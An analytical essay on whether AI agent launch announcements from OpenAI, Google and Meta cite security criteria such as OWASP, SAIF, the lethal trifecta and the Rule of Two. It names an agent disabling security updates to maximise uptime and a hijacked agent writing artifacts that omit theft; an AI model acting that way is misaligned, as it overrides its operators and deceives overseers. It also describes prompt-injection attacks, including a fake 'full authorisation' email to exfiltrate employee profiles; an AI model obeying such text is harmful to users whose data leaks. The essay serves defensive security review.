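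The announcement has the plainest comparison of risk before and after a launch in any of the six documents. OpenAI writes that the new safeguards significantly reduce the risk, but that the agent's expanded tools and larger audience mean its "overall risk profile is higher". Applying a feature-risk criterion should produce this kind of statement, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it reached its conclusion.

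A company can also borrow an idea in a weaker form. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user before buying something or sending an email. In tests, the agent asked before 91% of the relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before at least 99.9% of the critical ones, such as payments. These are good results, but OWASP wants the approval step outside the model. If OpenAI had cited OWASP, readers would have had an obvious reason to ask about this difference.

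OpenAI had one control of the stronger kind. When ChatGPT agent used its visual browser in an email or bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. By October, when it announced Atlas, OpenAI promised a pause only on "specific sensitive sites", with financial institutions as the example. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT Work could keep working on projects while the user was away, for instance by updating a presentation when new feedback arrived by email.

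In one year, OpenAI went from an agent that users had to watch while it worked in their mailbox to one that can act on incoming mail without supervision. The trifecta gives the same result for both, because both can read private data and outside text and send data out. OWASP's test and Meta's rule both account for the loss of supervision. OpenAI replaced it with user and administrator controls and an automated review of important actions before they happen. Meta might accept that review as another reliable means of validation if OpenAI showed that it was reliable.

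The announcement of ChatGPT Work describes the product's controls but doesn't explain what they are for. It doesn't mention prompt injection or compare the product's risk with that of earlier products. OpenAI did publish injection tests for GPT-5.6, the model behind ChatGPT Work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concludes that the model's resistance to direct attacks improved, but that the results for indirect attacks, which arrive in material the model reads, mean that security depends on the surrounding permissions and controls.

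Antigravity's announcement does not discuss security. Google promotes the agent's ability to work across the editor, terminal and browser without a person stepping in. Instead of tedious logs, the agent produces "Artifacts", such as task lists, plans, screenshots and recordings, which the user can check at a glance.

Google's observability principle requires a record of the agent's actual tool calls and their parameters. The agent makes the artifacts itself, so if a hostile web page took control of it, it could write a plan that left out the theft. Artifacts may be a good way to review code, but they can't replace a log that the agent doesn't control.

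Google had disclosed the danger elsewhere. Five days after the announcement, Willison noted that Google's page for security researchers listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity. Google published that list to tell researchers which reports would not earn a reward. A programmer deciding whether to install Antigravity would have had little reason to look there.

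### Whether companies cite their own criteria

Google and Meta have the best reason to name a criterion at launch, since each wrote one. Parker nearly names one when he says that Chrome's team built on "agent security principles", but he doesn't say whose principles they are or mention SAIF. Still, his post covers all three principles that Díaz and Olive set out seven months earlier. Google Cloud presents the same three principles in full to professional customers.

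Meta says it developed the Rule of Two to protect people and its own systems, but every agent in its post is hypothetical, including the Email-Bot and the travel assistant. The post doesn't identify any Meta product that follows the rule, so an outsider who wanted to check whether Meta follows it would have to start by examining the products themselves.

CoSAI's principles are the least visible of the three. Google and OpenAI were founding sponsors of the coalition, but neither cites the principles in the six documents. Timing reasonably explains the omission for ChatGPT agent, which launched in the same month that CoSAI published the principles. It doesn't explain the omission from the later launches or from OpenAI's guide for corporate security chiefs, which cites several other bodies.

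### What OpenAI tells corporate customers

That guide appeared in August 2026, a month after ChatGPT Work. In it, OpenAI cites OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency, OWASP's list for agents, Google's SAIF and work by the US standards agency NIST. It calls these frameworks and protocols, many of which people are now extending for agents. To assess a particular agent, OpenAI offers three concepts of its own: reachable surface, effective blast radius and maximum completed effect.

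OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface includes the sensitive records it can read and the outside messages it can draft. If it can also send those messages without approval, its maximum completed effect might be delivering a customer's records to a stranger. If someone independent of the agent must approve each message, the agent should be able to complete only a draft on its own.

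An attack may still do a lot of damage. OpenAI points out that approval doesn't change what sensitive records the agent has already read, or stop those records from leaving by another permitted path. If the app loads images in the draft, for example, the records could leave before anyone reaches the approval screen. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what the agent can read and what it can send. An agent that can open only the case it is working on can't leak the whole customer database, whichever path an attacker finds.

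Unlike the trifecta, these concepts can be used to identify further changes once an agent has all three elements. If the company gave this agent access to more sensitive records, its blast radius would grow. But OpenAI supplies no scale, so two reviewers could agree that the radius had grown and disagree about whether it had grown enough to matter.

The invoice example shows why a spending limit isn't enough. When the agent tries to renew a subscription, CoSAI's sample payment rule could let the payment through if the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit. OpenAI objects that signing a contract has legal consequences and was never part of processing invoices. To catch this, the software must check the action against the agent's assigned task, which raises the same baseline problem as OWASP's test.

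OpenAI also uses OWASP's term in its own way. In the guide's list of failures to test for, "tool misuse and excessive agency" means that approved capabilities combine into an unintended business effect. OWASP's entry is mainly about powers an agent shouldn't have, whereas in OpenAI's usage the company has approved each power separately. OpenAI's meaning is closer to a combination test. The guide also warns about pairing sensitive data with a way to send it out, and about a command line with unrestricted network access. OpenAI wants companies to test such combinations routinely.

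The guide's closing checklist has the most useful advice for anyone reviewing a launch. In it, OpenAI tells companies to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments that could change its impact. OpenAI also tells them to document how the agent could fail, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval before they expand its reach. An update may add a write function to a read-only connector, so OpenAI wants the new function kept off until someone has reviewed it.

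OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Work would have been a natural place to show how this practical feature-review procedure works, because the product combines new tools, wider data access and more autonomy. OpenAI may well have done such a review internally, but the announcement doesn't include the results.

The guide is also stricter than OpenAI's earlier launch of ChatGPT agent. It says advisory checks, such as a model that reviews actions, should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation, which is a check of this kind, although the company also used monitors, site restrictions and the pause in sensitive accounts.

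### What Google and governments tell other builders

Google cites OWASP in its advice to Android developers. Android Developers defines excessive agency under the heading "OWASP Risk Description" and describes what could go wrong on a phone. An attacker who took control of the model might make it send text messages, make in-app purchases or read local databases. They could also make it repeat resource-intensive operations until the app stopped responding and the battery ran down.

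The Android page also clarifies what counts as a high-impact action, which OWASP's 2025 entry mostly leaves open. The page's examples are deleting data, making purchases, sending messages and changing critical settings, and developers should always require a confirmation dialog for these. Chrome's agent is also supposed to ask before making purchases or sending messages. Google therefore seems to hold its own browser to much the same standard, but it names the source of that standard only when advising others.

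The advice fits Antigravity less well. Google warns app developers against giving a model an open-ended tool that can run any shell command, but Antigravity's agent works through a terminal. A coding agent has a much better reason to need such a tool than a shopping app does, though its safety then has to come from other limits, such as which files and sites the agent can reach. Antigravity's announcement does not mention those limits.

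Agencies from five countries group the same dangers differently in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026. Their five categories are privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural and accountability risks.

Privilege risk is close to OWASP's excessive permissions. The agencies imagine a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers and approves payments without setting off an alert. One example of design and configuration risk is software that checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and relies on that result from then on.

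Behaviour risk covers both attacks, such as prompt injection, and mistakes. For example, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. Structural risk arises when connected agents and tools pass errors or hostile instructions to one another. None of the five classes corresponds to the trifecta of private data, outside text and outbound channels, so a reviewer working through the classes might examine each element separately without noticing that one agent combines all three.

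The government agencies are much more cautious than the companies. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT Work for monthly accounts, sales records and email. An organisation that followed the agencies' advice literally would have to rule out most of those uses.

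### Why the names are missing

Neither company explains the omission in these documents, so the explanation has to come from where the names do and don't appear.

The simplest explanation is that the criteria are for people who build and run agents, while most launch documents are for people who use them. That would explain why OpenAI cites OWASP to corporate security chiefs and Google cites it to app developers. Someone deciding whether to connect their mailbox to ChatGPT will get more from advice to disconnect apps they aren't using than from a reference to LLM06, OWASP's entry on excessive agency.

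Writing for a general audience can't fully explain the missing citations, because two of the six documents are for experts. Parker discusses the same-origin policy, a browser rule that keeps websites from accessing one another's data, and offers researchers up to $20,000 for breaking Chrome's new boundaries. OpenAI's system card includes a numbered list of research papers. Readers of either document would have understood a reference to OWASP or SAIF.

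A less flattering possible explanation is that developers avoid naming a test because people would then apply it. The launch documents for the agents in ChatGPT, Atlas and Chrome describe all three elements of the trifecta, at least before safeguards are considered. A company that cited the trifecta would have to explain why it was launching the product anyway. It might also face the kind of scrutiny that followed Shihipar's tweet, which Willison quoted before asking for independent confirmation. Meta faced similar scrutiny when it labelled some combinations "safe", and had to withdraw the word.

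On the other hand, OpenAI has openly admitted risk. It wrote in the Atlas announcement that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". The next day its security chief called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement that Willison welcomed for its openness. A company trying to hide the danger wouldn't do this. But admitting a general danger is easier than saying that a product has failed a particular test, so the admissions don't rule this explanation out.

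Developers may also prefer measured attack rates, which look more precise than a yes-or-no criterion. The system card for ChatGPT agent reports how often the model resisted various attacks, compared in most cases with two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent:

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator 4o | Operator o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft on web pages, text browser | 99.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
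| Similar attacks found by human testers, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first go and fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

These figures measure only the model, without the other safeguards. They are useful, and they show that the new agent did worse than the better version of Operator on both kinds of theft in the visual browser. OpenAI relied on testing again when it later defended Atlas. Its *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes a new class of attacks that OpenAI's automated testing found and a model trained to resist them.

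But an attack's success rate doesn't measure what the agent has the power to do, which the criteria cover. Suppose an update halves an attack's chance of success from 10% to 5% but also lets the agent reach 1,000 records instead of 100. If a successful attack takes every record within reach, the expected loss per attempt rises from 10 records to 50. The published rate would improve, and only a review of the agent's powers would show that the update had increased the risk.

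A rate also depends on which attacks the developer tried. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. A message disguised as routine company business said that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and submit the details to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

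Attack rates do little to explain the missing names, because only one of the six documents, the system card, includes any for prompt injection. Parker writes that his team uses attack success rates to judge engineering changes, but he doesn't publish them. The other four announcements include neither a rate nor the name of a test.

Nothing requires developers to cite the criteria. OWASP, Google, CoSAI and Meta all offer voluntary guidance, and none of them asks developers to publish their results.

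OpenAI does cite a framework that it has bound itself to follow. Both documents for ChatGPT agent name its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. One of the framework's thresholds is whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this threshold, but treated it as if it had and activated the safeguards that the framework requires. The system card devotes far more space to biological risk than to prompt injection, although prompt injection was the danger most directly connected to the agent's new tools.

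OpenAI is willing to name a framework at launch and explain what follows from it. Its Preparedness Framework has a threshold, a consequence for crossing it and a commitment to act, and none of the industry's tests for agents has all three. That difference seems to me a better explanation for OpenAI's choice of framework than embarrassment or a preference for numbers.

The lack of a requirement can't be the only cause, because nothing required OpenAI to cite OWASP in its guide or Google to cite it for Android. Readers in both cases had security work to do, and a well-known source could help them do it. The intended reader and the lack of a requirement together explain most of the pattern. Parker's post is harder to explain, because it had expert readers and described a design that matched Google's own principles.

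### Meeting a criterion without citing it

A feature can meet a criterion whether or not its developer mentions it. Chrome's agent follows Google's three principles more closely than many products whose makers might cite them, and a company could cite OWASP and still ship a carelessly built product. Counting citations in launch documents is therefore a poor measure of how safe companies' agents are.

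The facts in the document are more useful to an outsider than the name of a test. A reader can come close to applying every test to Chrome's agent from Parker's post alone, because he explains what the agent reads, where it can send data and when it must ask the user.

ChatGPT Work's announcement gives enough detail for a partial risk assessment. The agent can read the company's files and emailed customer feedback, which an attacker could write. It can also build websites, share them publicly and update them as the underlying information changes. The announcement doesn't establish whether a hostile email could get confidential sales figures onto a public page, because that depends on the approvals that the user and the administrator have chosen.

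Readers can identify the editor, terminal and browser from Antigravity's announcement, but Google doesn't say there which websites the browser may open or which files are off limits. Those were the two details that mattered when PromptArmor showed how to steal a programmer's cloud access keys through Antigravity.

A shared criterion would also make products easier to compare. Parker describes lists of permitted sites, while OpenAI lists things the Atlas agent cannot do, so a reader cannot easily tell which browser would let an attacker do more. After the Atlas launch, Willison asked for a deep explanation of how it avoided prompt injection, because the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times.
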